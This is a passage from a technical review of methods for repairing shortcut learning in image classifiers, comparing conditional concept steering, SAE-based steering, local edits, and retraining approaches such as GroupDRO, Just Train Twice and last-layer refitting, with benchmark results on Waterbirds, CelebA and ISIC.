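where z is the average representation of images with none of those artefacts. For one direction of length 1, this is the usual P-ClArC formula.

Suppressing a concept only under certain conditions helps when the concept is a shortcut for one label and real evidence for another. For example, a classifier may rely on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs to recognize horses, and its direction for hurdles may overlap with the one for stripes. Suppressing the hurdle direction only when the classifier predicts "horse" lets it keep using stripes to recognize zebras. A condition also helps when the direction is imprecise. In a skin-lesion network, the direction for light reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis.

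The method worked best in a test with computer-generated birds. Bareeva and colleagues put a green box beside a third of the training birds of one species and labeled them as the other species. A ResNet-18 then got 98.8% of ordinary test birds right but only 12.1% of birds with the box, which fits 4 out of 33. With the box direction suppressed in every image, the model got all 33 right, but its accuracy on ordinary birds fell to 40.1%. With the direction suppressed only when the detector found a box, the model got 32 of the 33 right and was 97.6% accurate on ordinary birds.

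After unconditional suppression, VGG16 mislabelled every bird with a box. Suppressing the box only when the network predicted the wrongly favoured species prevented this damage but did not fix the original fault, and both scores were exactly the same as before any correction. The edit was apparently pushing birds towards that species, so it could not change the prediction for images already assigned to it.

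The second test used ISIC photographs with three natural artefacts: bandages, skin markers and reflections. The researchers also pasted a reflection onto every test image. Reflections normally appear with one benign diagnosis, so most of the altered images, like those in minority groups, pair the reflection with a label it rarely appears with. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Test images | No correction | Every image | If favoured label predicted | If artefact detected | If both |
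|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18 | reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16 | clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16 | reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

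Conditional suppression preserved nearly all the accuracy on clean images, except in EfficientNet-B0 with the label condition, where accuracy fell by 6.7 points. For VGG16 on images with reflections, unconditional suppression had the highest accuracy, but it probably gained much of this by choosing common diagnoses more often. Its F1 score, averaged over the eight diagnoses, was 24.3%, compared with 32.1% for the label condition. In EfficientNet-B0, unconditional suppression gave an average F1 of 8.5%, which is what a network would score by giving every lesion the most common diagnosis.

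The edit can do harm even when the artefact is detected correctly. The original test set seems to contain 56 images with natural artefacts, mostly from the classes that the artefacts favour. EfficientNet-B0 classified 47 of them correctly before correction and 33 or 34 afterwards, whether or not the correction was conditional. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared several other ClArC methods in 2026 but left this one out because it was too recent.

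### What happens when the detector misses

Bareeva and colleagues' detectors were 89 to 100% accurate on held-out images, and the VGG16 detector for reflections was 93.4% accurate. But on the images with added reflections, detector-based suppression raised VGG16's accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 36.7 for unconditional suppression. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to corrections that failed to trigger. If steering helped each detected image as much as it did in the unconditional version, the detector found only about a fifth of the reflections. This estimate is rough because the unconditional version also suppressed the other two artefacts.

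*S²COPE* (2026) finds ISIC images with coloured patches to filter training data. Its precision was 95.5% and its recall 83.4%, so it missed about one patched image in six. If a detector with that recall missed images at random, steering only the detected images would raise a worst group's accuracy from 35% to about 68%, compared with 75% if every image were detected.

The detector's misses are unlikely to be random. Nearly all bandages in biased training data appear beside benign lesions, so a detector that partly relies on the lesion will miss bandages beside malignant ones, where steering is most needed. Overall recall can stay high despite these misses. Suppose 1,000 lesions have a bandage and 10 of them are malignant. A detector that finds the bandage beside 980 of the 990 benign lesions and 2 of the 10 malignant ones has a recall of 98.2%, but it leaves 80% of the minority group uncorrected.

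An engineer should therefore measure the detector's recall separately for each group. Lowering the detector's threshold may also be worthwhile, since false alarms do comparatively little harm. Unconditional suppression lowered ResNet-18's score on clean skin images by 22 points, so false alarms on a random 10% of them would lower it by about 2.

Better labels also help limit side effects. Pahde and colleagues estimate a direction from a few known cases and rank the remaining images by their component along it. They then check the highest-ranked images by hand and re-estimate the direction with the corrected labels. Ranking each class separately would stop the majority group from filling the top of the list.

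The label condition, which applies the edit only when the network predicts "benign", needs no detector. It always triggers when a bandage makes a network call a malignant lesion benign. This may be why it did better than the detector in all three networks on images with added reflections. With only two labels, however, it can improve worst-group accuracy even if the removed direction is irrelevant. The edit can change "benign" predictions to "malignant" but never the reverse, so accuracy on malignant lesions cannot fall, whatever direction the engineer removes. Removing a random direction is therefore an essential control for checking whether the chosen direction matters.

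### Refusing to steer when the SAE describes an image badly

An SAE trained on one kind of photograph may reconstruct another kind poorly, which makes its features an unreliable basis for steering. *Beyond Interpretability* measures this for each image with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU(h) = ‖ε(h)‖² ÷ ‖h − μ‖²

Here ε(h) is the reconstruction error and μ is the average representation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU above 1 means the SAE does worse than always using μ as the reconstruction.

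The paper's steering method, VS2, tries to raise CLIP's general accuracy and does not target shortcuts. It multiplies the strengths of an image's active features by γ, decodes them, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. It then adds λ times the difference to the original representation and restores the original length. Before that last step, the result is

h′ = h + α(h − b) − αε(h), with α = λ(γ − 1)

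where b is a constant in the SAE that lies close to the average representation. VS2 therefore pushes each image away from the average, along with an error that is about √FVU times as long as the intended push.

The researchers trained one general SAE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which contain everyday images, and on CUB-200, the bird photographs from which Waterbirds takes its birds. On CIFAR-100, the average FVU was about 0.21, so the error was roughly 46% as long as the push, and steering raised accuracy by 3.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the FVU was about 0.44, the error was roughly 66% as long as the push, and accuracy rose by 3.1 points. On CUB-200, the FVU was about 1.93, the error was roughly 139% as long as the push, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points, even though the SAE's training data included those birds.

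Their gate skips steering when an image's FVU exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold without labels, so that a given share of CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images have an FVU below it. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the strictest setting (90%) and the loosest (99.5%), with the share of images steered in brackets.

| Dataset | No steering | SAE trained on this dataset | General SAE, no gate | Strictest gate | Loosest gate |
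|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 24.9 (0%) | 24.9 (0.2%) |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 54.8 | 45.8 | 51.8 (0.1%) | 52.1 (15%) |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 78.4 (2%) | 78.8 (35%) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 30.4 (54%) | 31.7 (92%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.3 (99.9%) | 64.6 (100%) |

On Aircraft and SUN, the gate prevented losses of about 6 points by switching off nearly all the steering. It also switched off nearly all the steering on Caltech101, where ungated steering would have gained 1.2 points. On EuroSAT, the strictest gate gave lower accuracy than either steering every image or steering none, so FVU didn't identify the images that steering would harm. Training an SAE on unlabelled images from each dataset improved accuracy on all of these datasets, which suggests that a better SAE helps more than a gate.

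Two of the Tiny-ImageNet figures conflict. The loosest gate left about 66 of the 10,000 validation images unsteered, yet accuracy was 1.1 points (109 images) lower than without the gate. The two figures must come from different settings.

*Beyond Interpretability* doesn't test the gate on minority groups, where it could fail in the same way as a detector. An SAE trained on few images of waterbirds on land may reconstruct them poorly, and the gate would then exclude the images that most need correction. Comparing FVU between groups would show whether this happens.

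Two simpler precautions clearly improved accuracy in the same experiments. One is to add the change to the original representation instead of replacing it with the SAE's output. On Tiny-ImageNet, with an SAE trained on that dataset, replacement cut accuracy from 56.6% to 36.3%, while VS2, which adds the change, raised it to 58.1%. The other is to steer only the last layer. On CIFAR-100, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 64.0% without steering, 68.1% when only the last layer was steered, 65.7% with the last two layers and 59.4% with the last three.

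### Steering only part of the image

If a reflection in the corner of a photograph activates the same feature as a white patch on the lesion, switching the feature off everywhere removes both. A local edit could remove the reflection and keep the patch.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one SAE on CLIP's image patches and another on its representation of the whole image. A sparse matrix C predicts the global features from the local ones averaged over all patches. To suppress local feature j within a region, they multiply its strength by 1 + δ in the patches there, with δ between 0 and −1. They then compute the resulting change in the predicted global features,

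Δ = ReLU(Cm′ + b) − ReLU(Cm + b)

where m and m′ are the averaged local features before and after the edit, and b is a constant. They add Δ to the actual global features, set any negative values to zero, and pass the result to a linear classifier. Using only the difference means that an image with no edit keeps its original prediction, even though C captures just 80% or so of the variance in the global features.

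The researchers used photographs in which people had outlined parts of objects, such as a bird's wing or a snake's body. For each part, the researchers chose the local feature that best matched the outlines, suppressed it inside the outline, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The largest average drop was 16.7 points, for snake bodies. Suppressing the same feature outside the outline had much less effect, and suppressing randomly chosen features had almost none.

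Both controls are easy to pass. The random features were probably already inactive, as in Joseph and colleagues' test, since only about 12 of the 8,192 local features are active in a patch. The chosen feature is also likely to be weak outside the outline, because the researchers selected it for matching the area inside.

The test shows that local features affect the predictions, but it removes useful evidence, which lowers confidence in answers that may be right. Benou and Riklin Raviv didn't test shortcuts or minority groups. In their one example of a repair, amplifying a "flask" feature on a water bottle corrected a prediction of "disk brake". However, a person who already knew the right answer chose the feature and the region.

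Even before any steering, the classifier built on these features is slightly less accurate, scoring 78.4% on ImageNet compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own representation. Every image also needs a mask, as with Evidence Reset. Pahde and colleagues can produce masks automatically by tracing an artefact's direction back to the pixels responsible for it. This works for bandages, rulers and pacemakers, but a change in brightness has no location to mask, and a ruler may cover part of the lesion.

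The local SAE also reads patches from CLIP's second-to-last layer, by which point a shortcut may have spread beyond the mask.

### Choosing the change that disturbs other features least

The remaining approach keeps the aim of the edit but looks for a gentler way to achieve it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let h be the original representation and d the concept direction, both scaled to length 1, and let t be the component along d that the engineer wants. The steered representation x is the solution to

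minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = t

Steering a representation from h to x changes its component along another feature f by f·(x − h). The quantity to minimise is the average squared change over all other features, which equals (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those features. Collateral damage here means this change in other features, whereas in *SwordBench* it means a loss of accuracy. Nobody can list every feature, so the researchers replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over many ordinary representations. This penalises changes more heavily in directions where representations are usually large.

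If changes in all directions are penalized equally, it is best to rotate h straight towards d until its component along d is as large as required. The same is true if the aim is to limit the worst possible change and the other features are perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to d. In other cases, the algorithm starts from the rotated vector and takes small steps that reduce the penalty while keeping the vector's length and its component along d fixed.

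Nguyen and colleagues tested the method, called COAST, on four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often steering produced the intended behaviour and how accurate the models remained on six unrelated tasks. At equal steering success, COAST was up to 20 points more accurate on those tasks than adding a vector. It did little better than plain rotation. Averaged over steering strengths, the difference was −0.7 to +2.1 points in steering success and −0.3 to +0.3 points in task accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the vector's length, and little from the weighting by Σ. COAST slowed the models by 0.9 to 4%.

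On one model, the quantity that COAST minimises had a strong negative correlation with accuracy (below −0.9 on every task). However, stronger steering both raises this quantity and lowers accuracy, so many other measures of the size of the change would correlate with accuracy in a similar way.

The researchers tested no image classifiers, and there is a reason to doubt that the method would repair a shortcut well. Without the length constraint, the problem has a simple solution:

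h′ = h − (d·h − t) · Σ⁻¹d ÷ (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

If Σ weights all directions equally, the formula is ordinary projection to a reference value. Otherwise it moves the representation along Σ⁻¹d, which can transfer the shortcut to other features. In the earlier two-number example, water raised only the first number, while brightness affected both. With that example's covariance as Σ and t = 0, the formula sets the first number to zero and adds half its old value to the second. Water now raises the second number by 0.5, so a classifier that uses that number still depends on water. Ordinary projection along the true direction would have removed this dependence.

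The closest evidence from images is the comparison of directions by Zaigrajew and colleagues. The weights of a linear SVM point roughly along Σ⁻¹d. On ISIC with DINOv2, removing that direction lowered performance on images without the concept by 1.6 points (±2.3), compared with 9.0 points (±6.7) for the difference of means. But in the watermark tests, removing the SVM direction left more of the shortcut's effect than removing the difference of means did, as the calculation would suggest.

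An engineer could instead choose a Σ that protects the features the label depends on, but the concept direction must still be accurate. The earlier bird classifier had an inaccurate background direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the edit keeps the bird value fixed and sets the component along that direction to zero, the background value becomes −0.75 times the bird value. The score is then 2·bird − 2.25·bird = −0.25·bird, which is wrong for all four groups.

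## When is it better to retrain than to steer?

Steering along an inaccurate direction can ruin a classifier because the later layers keep the weights they learned from unedited representations. Retraining lets those weights adapt, but it produces a new classifier that the engineer has to test from scratch.

### Three ways to retrain

GroupDRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group:

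minimise over the network's weights: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's q by exp(η × that group's loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the q values to add up to 1. It then scales each image's effect on the network by its group's q, so groups with high losses count more. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, but every training image needs a group label.

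A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so even the worst group's training loss is near zero and GroupDRO has little to correct. With standard settings on CelebA, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised it to 86.7%, and further tuning raised it to 88.9%. Balancing the groups accounts for most of the improvement. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy reached 83.3% on CelebA and 88.0% on Waterbirds, within 6 points of GroupDRO.

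Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training set. They train a network for a limited time, collect the training images it gets wrong in a set E, and train a final network that gives those images λ times the weight:

total loss = λ · (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

The first network mostly learns the shortcut, so its errors are concentrated in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, the error set E contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of E but 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each image in E with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters more than the particular images.

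Just Train Twice still needs group labels on validation images to choose λ and the length of the first training run. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with ordinary training. But a few labels are enough, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images.

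The third method, deep feature reweighting, refits only the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested whether ordinary training teaches a network to recognise the birds. Their ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on Waterbirds, but 93.7% when the test birds were shown on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with no mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on the usual test and 94% on grey. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their final decisions relied too heavily on the background.

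The repair replaces the last layer with a logistic regression, fitted to the same representations on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues drew these images from the validation data. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so a balanced set has 532. They averaged the weights of regressions fitted to ten such sets. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, well above the best projection results of Gupta and colleagues, though they used a different kind of network.

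### Why refitting the last layer resembles steering

Projection at the last layer has the same effect as setting w·v, the classifier's weight on the concept direction, to zero. Refitting on balanced data lowers this weight because the background doesn't help predict the label in that data, so any weight on it only adds errors.

A third option is to penalise reliance on the concept during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such penalties. It proves that, for a linear last layer on a fixed representation, each penalty equals a positive constant times (w·v)². All seven therefore push w·v towards 0, which is also the target of projection.

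Projection leaves the other weights unchanged, while refitting and penalties adjust them, which can make up for a poor direction. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) made the two-number bird classifier wrong on all four groups. But the remaining quantity, 0.8·bird − 0.6·background, is positive for both kinds of waterbird (0.2 on water and 1.4 on land) and negative for both kinds of landbird. The old weights multiply it by −0.2, which reverses every answer. Refitting the last layer after the projection would give it a positive weight and classify all four groups correctly.

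An engineer who combines the two methods needs to keep the projection in place after training. Fel and colleagues point out that a last layer trained on projected representations receives no training signal along v, so its initial weight in that direction remains and affects the output if the projection is removed.

### Training against a concept direction

P-ClArC has a retraining counterpart, the augmenting variant A-ClArC. During fine-tuning, A-ClArC sets every image's component along the artefact direction to the average for images with the artefact. Since the artefact then appears with every label, the later layers learn to ignore it.

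Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise the network's sensitivity to the artefact directly. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds this term to the training loss:

λ · (∇s(h) · v)²

Here ∇s(h) is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training freezes all layers up to the one where v was estimated, so that the direction v stays valid. The engineer has to know which example images contain the artefact, but not where in the image it is. For VGG16, the penalty made training about 20% slower.

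They compared the variants on three networks and four datasets: hand X-rays, skin lesions, ImageNet photographs and CelebA faces. For the first three datasets, they added an artefact to every image in the biased test set. For CelebA, the biased test set contained real photographs of people wearing collars. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 12 combinations of network and dataset.

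| Method | Clean images | Biased images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.9 | 53.7 |
| P-ClArC (projection) | 69.5 | 56.7 |
| A-ClArC (artefact added in training) | 79.2 | 64.7 |
| RR-ClArC (gradient penalty) | 79.1 | 72.4 |

Projection gave inconsistent results. With VGG16 on brightened hand X-rays, it scored 77.4% on biased images, almost the same as the gradient penalty (77.7%). With EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%, while the penalty lowered it only to 78.7%. The penalty can also target a single label. Dreyer and colleagues used it to train a network to ignore timestamps when recognising a tench (a kind of fish), while the network continued to use related features to recognise digital clocks.

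Fel and colleagues, who call this approach reliance shaping, tested such penalties in a harder setting. They built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. GroupDRO and Just Train Twice cannot work with this data because it has no minority groups. The researchers estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for the type of bird.

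They then trained every layer of a small DINOv2 model with a penalty at its final representation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 93% to 97.7% depending on the penalty, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training. Each test group has only 128 images, so a score near 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, which makes the ranking of the penalties uncertain.

When DINOv2 was frozen and only the layers on top were trained, all seven penalties reached at least 94% accuracy, and projection roughly matched that. A penalty therefore has little advantage in accuracy over projection when the representation is fixed. However, these projections were in place while the top layers trained, so the result doesn't show that projecting a direction out of a finished classifier works equally well.

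The researchers found a similar result with chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the shortcut was the drain used to treat it. Ordinary training on perfectly confounded images gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Both penalties and projection closed most of the gap, though with 25 test patients per group the standard error is about 10 points. The researchers estimated the drain direction from 600 radiographs labeled for both the disease and the drain, and an engineer with those labels could simply refit the last layer instead.

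### Can the concept still be monitored?

After a repair, an engineer may still want to detect the shortcut, for example to flag unusual images for review. Fel and colleagues checked whether the original background direction still detected water. If it didn't, they trained new linear and nonlinear detectors.

With DINOv2 frozen, the penalties did not change the original detector's accuracy, while projection reduced it to near chance on the edited representation. With all layers trainable and the penalty applied at the final layer, the gradient penalty kept the original detector near-perfect, but the penalties that produced the most accurate classifiers brought it close to chance. A new nonlinear detector also failed under those penalties, which suggests that the network had stopped representing the background at that layer. One of these penalties multiplies the gradient term by the image's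 component along v. Training can reduce this product by making the later layers ignore the background or by making the earlier layers stop encoding it.

Training can also change the direction along which a network represents a concept. When the researchers penalised a fixed direction for the background, the network began to represent the background along a different one. Re-estimating the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. A steering direction can become outdated in the same way if somebody later fine-tunes the network.

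Linear erasure at a middle layer did not remove all the information about land and water. After the researchers applied LEACE at the ninth block and kept training the whole network, a new linear detector there had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within two layers. LEACE had made the average representations for land and water equal, but the activations still varied together in different ways for the two, and later layers could use that difference. The risk is probably lower when a finished network's weights stay frozen, because the network has not been trained to use this leftover information.

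### Training with image regions

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, specify what a vision transformer should use instead of what it should ignore. A language model proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the training images. An explanation method then gives each position p a relevance Φₚ between 0 and 1 for the network's prediction. Fine-tuning minimises

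−0.5 · (mean of log Φₚ inside the concept regions) − 1.2 · (mean of log(1 − Φₚ) outside them)

together with a term that reinforces the network's own predictions. This fine-tuning uses 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and nobody has to draw masks or label groups.

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet models get them wrong. Accuracy also rose from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds, poses and viewpoints, and from 81.5% to 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet images. Across four models, classes left out of the fine-tuning gained about as much on ImageNet-A (8.0 points) as those included (7.3 points).

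The evidence that concepts matter is weaker. Masks of the whole object gave 24.1% on ImageNet-A, 2 points less than concept masks. But in another comparison in the same paper, the concept method also scored 24.1%, and removing the term that rewards relevance inside the concept regions did not change its score. Removing the term that penalises relevance outside them lowered it to 19.1%. On this test, most of the benefit seems to come from training the network not to rely on the background.

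Elisha and colleagues don't measure worst-group accuracy, and their method could reinforce a shortcut. They give "water" as an example of useful context for recognising a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included water would train the network to use the cue the engineer wants to remove.

Better explanations also don't guarantee better decisions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and used patches, matching backgrounds or colour casts as shortcuts. Penalties on explanations increased the share of relevance on the clothes by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcuts no longer matched the labels. Adding training images that showed only the clothes raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These accuracy gains are optimistic, because Dembinsky and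 colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same test.

### What each approach costs

Most steering methods, including those of Gupta and colleagues and of Joseph and colleagues, also use group labels, first to find the feature and then to tune the strength or layer of the edit. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for repairing shortcuts use group labels for tuning, and recommend using them to fit the model as well. In their experiments on Waterbirds, refitting the last layer with the validation labels gave a worst-group accuracy 6 points higher than using the same labels to tune Just Train Twice.

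| | GroupDRO | Just Train Twice | Refitting the last layer | Penalty on a direction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group labels** | all training and validation images | validation images | a balanced set, often a few hundred images | examples with and without the shortcut; usually validation images too | examples with and without the shortcut; usually validation images too |
| **Access to weights** | change all of them | change all of them | change the last layer | change the layers after the direction, or all | change none, but edit representations |
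| **Compute** | a full training run per setting | up to two training runs per setting | minutes on one GPU | a period of fine-tuning | little for a direction, more to train an SAE; a small cost per image |
| **Reversibility** | restore the old network | restore the old network | restore the old last layer | restore the old weights | switch it off, even for single images |
| **New shortcut** | relabel the training set and retrain | relabel validation images, retune and retrain | build a new balanced set and refit | find a new direction and fine-tune again | find and tune a new direction or features |

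### The case for each side

Refitting the last layer is the method to try first if an engineer has a few hundred labelled images from every group. It takes little compute, adds none when the classifier runs, and works much better than projection on CelebA. It also shows whether the representation contains enough information about the object. If worst-group accuracy stays low after a careful refit, as it did for AlexNet on Waterbirds, switching off features is unlikely to do much better.

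Networks can discard important attributes before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. When this happens, more of the network has to change, or the classifier needs access to earlier layers. Hameed et al. fit the classifier to selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

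Refitting only the last layer can fall far short of training the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on pictures in which shape and texture suggest different objects, and measured how often it classified them by shape. Refitting the last layer on images without useful texture raised this share from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

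Steering works better than retraining when labels are scarce or incomplete. Ahsan and colleagues found this on ISIC, both with 25 labelled images per group and with labels from only one class. A last layer cannot learn to separate two classes when it is trained on images of only one.

Steering also makes it easier to repair additional shortcuts. With two labels and k binary shortcuts, there are 2^(k+1) groups, so five shortcuts make 64. Retraining on a balanced set requires images from every group, including combinations that may be very rare. To find the steering direction for a new shortcut, an engineer only needs images with and without it, preferably from the same class. Checking the repair still requires test images from as many groups as possible, because removing one shortcut can expose another.

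Steering leaves a network's weights unchanged, but this is a limited advantage. An engineer who can edit the network's internal layers can usually change its weights too, and one who receives only the final representations can either project out a direction or fit a new last layer. Leaving the weights unchanged matters more when several classifiers share one network. Retraining the shared layers to ignore gender could harm a classifier that depends on it, whereas steering can apply to one classifier's copy of the representation without affecting the others. Refitting that classifier's last layer also leaves the others unchanged.

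## Can a failure be repaired when nobody has labelled its cause?

Most of the repairs described so far start from a shortcut that somebody already suspects. But a deployed classifier may rely on a cue that nobody has thought of, and its users may notice only its mistakes. Several methods now search for such cues automatically. They work best on visible cues that occupy part of the image, and removing a cue they find may not help.

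Showing people explanations of a classifier's predictions is not enough. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Without a warning about possible cues, they gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation. With a warning, only participants who saw scores from Kim's concept-sensitivity test rejected the faulty models (a median rating of 2). That test covers only the concepts somebody supplies. On hand X-rays, it did not reliably detect reliance on a blurred background even when the researchers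 tested for blur directly.

### Finding the cue in the classifier's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* needs only a held-out set of images with ordinary class labels, called the audit set. For each class, the method takes the images that the classifier assigned to it, cuts them into patches and records each patch's representation just before the final layer. These numbers are never negative, so the method can approximate the table of representations A as a product of two smaller non-negative tables:

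A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives how strongly each concept appears in one patch. The researchers use ten concepts per class for photographs.

The method then examines the errors. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the classifier called a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it called a waterbird. For each error, the method computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the representation a, and moves the representation one large step towards the correct answer:

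a′ = a − d∇L

The classifier's weights stay the same. The method breaks both a and a′ into concepts and checks which ones the step switched on or off. A concept's score is the average of the rise in the share of false negatives that show it and the fall in the share of false positives that show it.

The step should mostly add the missing water to a waterbird on land, because the image already shows the features of a waterbird. For a landbird on water, it should remove the water. Suppose a water concept is active in 10% of the false negatives and 80% of the false positives, and the step switches it on in all the false negatives and off in all the false positives. Its score is the average of the two changes, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. A webbed-feet concept that starts out active in 80% of the false negatives and 20% of the false positives would score only (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The method flags concepts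 that score above 0.55.

With two labels and a linear final layer, the gradient contributes less than the name suggests. It points the same way for every false negative and the opposite way for every false positive, and differs only in length. Because the researchers use a very large step (d = 20,000), a concept that the classifier counts as evidence for the class should end up active in nearly all the false negatives and nearly none of the false positives, as in the example. The score then depends on how common the concept was before the step:

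score ≈ ½(1 + share of false positives with the concept − share of false negatives with the concept)

The method would therefore flag any such concept that is over 10 percentage points more common among false positives than among false negatives. A genuine feature can meet this condition too. If the classifier misses waterbirds whose feet are hidden and mistakes landbirds with similar feet for waterbirds, the method will flag feet.

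### How often it found the shortcut, and whether removing it helped

The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset. On Waterbirds, the method flagged 4.3 concepts per network on average, and background typically filled more than 80% of the patches that activated them most. Vegetation and open water appeared regularly, while autumn foliage appeared in about half the networks. Among concepts significantly associated with the background, the average correlation was 0.39 for flagged concepts and 0.15 for the others.

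The method was much less successful at finding gender in CelebA, where the corresponding correlations with gender were 0.16 and 0.12. The concepts it flagged included hair texture, lips, eye make-up and dark backgrounds. Signs of gender are spread over the whole face, and a method that analyses small patches cannot easily combine them into one concept.

To repair the classifier, the researchers subtracted the flagged concepts from each representation, then rescaled it to its original length. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. The coloured digits are handwritten numerals whose colour usually matches the label.

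| Dataset | No repair | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 (82.1) | 63.8 (86.4) | 43.7 (84.8) |
| CelebA | 43.4 (95.3) | 53.8 (94.9) | 45.4 (94.1) |
| Coloured digits | 31.2 (76.7) | 23.0 (76.4) | 11.1 (72.2) |

On Waterbirds, removing the flagged concepts clearly worked better than removing random ones. On CelebA, the results of random removal varied so much (±17.9) that the flagged concepts' 8-point advantage could be due to chance. On the digits, the method recovered the colours of nearly all classes, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy. Two other audit sets with different colour patterns produced no gain either. The researchers suggest that colour and shape overlap in the representation, so removing one damages the other.

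The method can also raise false alarms. In digit classifiers trained without a colour shortcut, it flagged one or two concepts on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another. An engineer should therefore compare accuracy before and after the removal. This can be done without group labels, for example by measuring accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which rose from 69.1% to 77.6% on Waterbirds.

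The Waterbirds result also benefited from some knowledge of the shortcut, because the researchers chose the patch size and the number of concepts with the help of masks that separate the bird from the background. CelebA is a fairer test because they reused the Waterbirds settings there. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes the Waterbirds audit set as biased, but its images come from the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds in the standard dataset. A sample with the same bias as the training data would contain far fewer waterbirds on land, and so fewer of the errors that reveal the shortcut.

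### Deleting the suspicious patches

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, search for groups of similar images instead of analysing errors. They average each validation image's patch vectors in the last layer of a vision transformer and sort the images into two clusters. They then take the 20 most typical images of each cluster and select the 200 patches that differ most from those of the other cluster. A multimodal language model captions these patches, and a second language model summarises what they might have in common.

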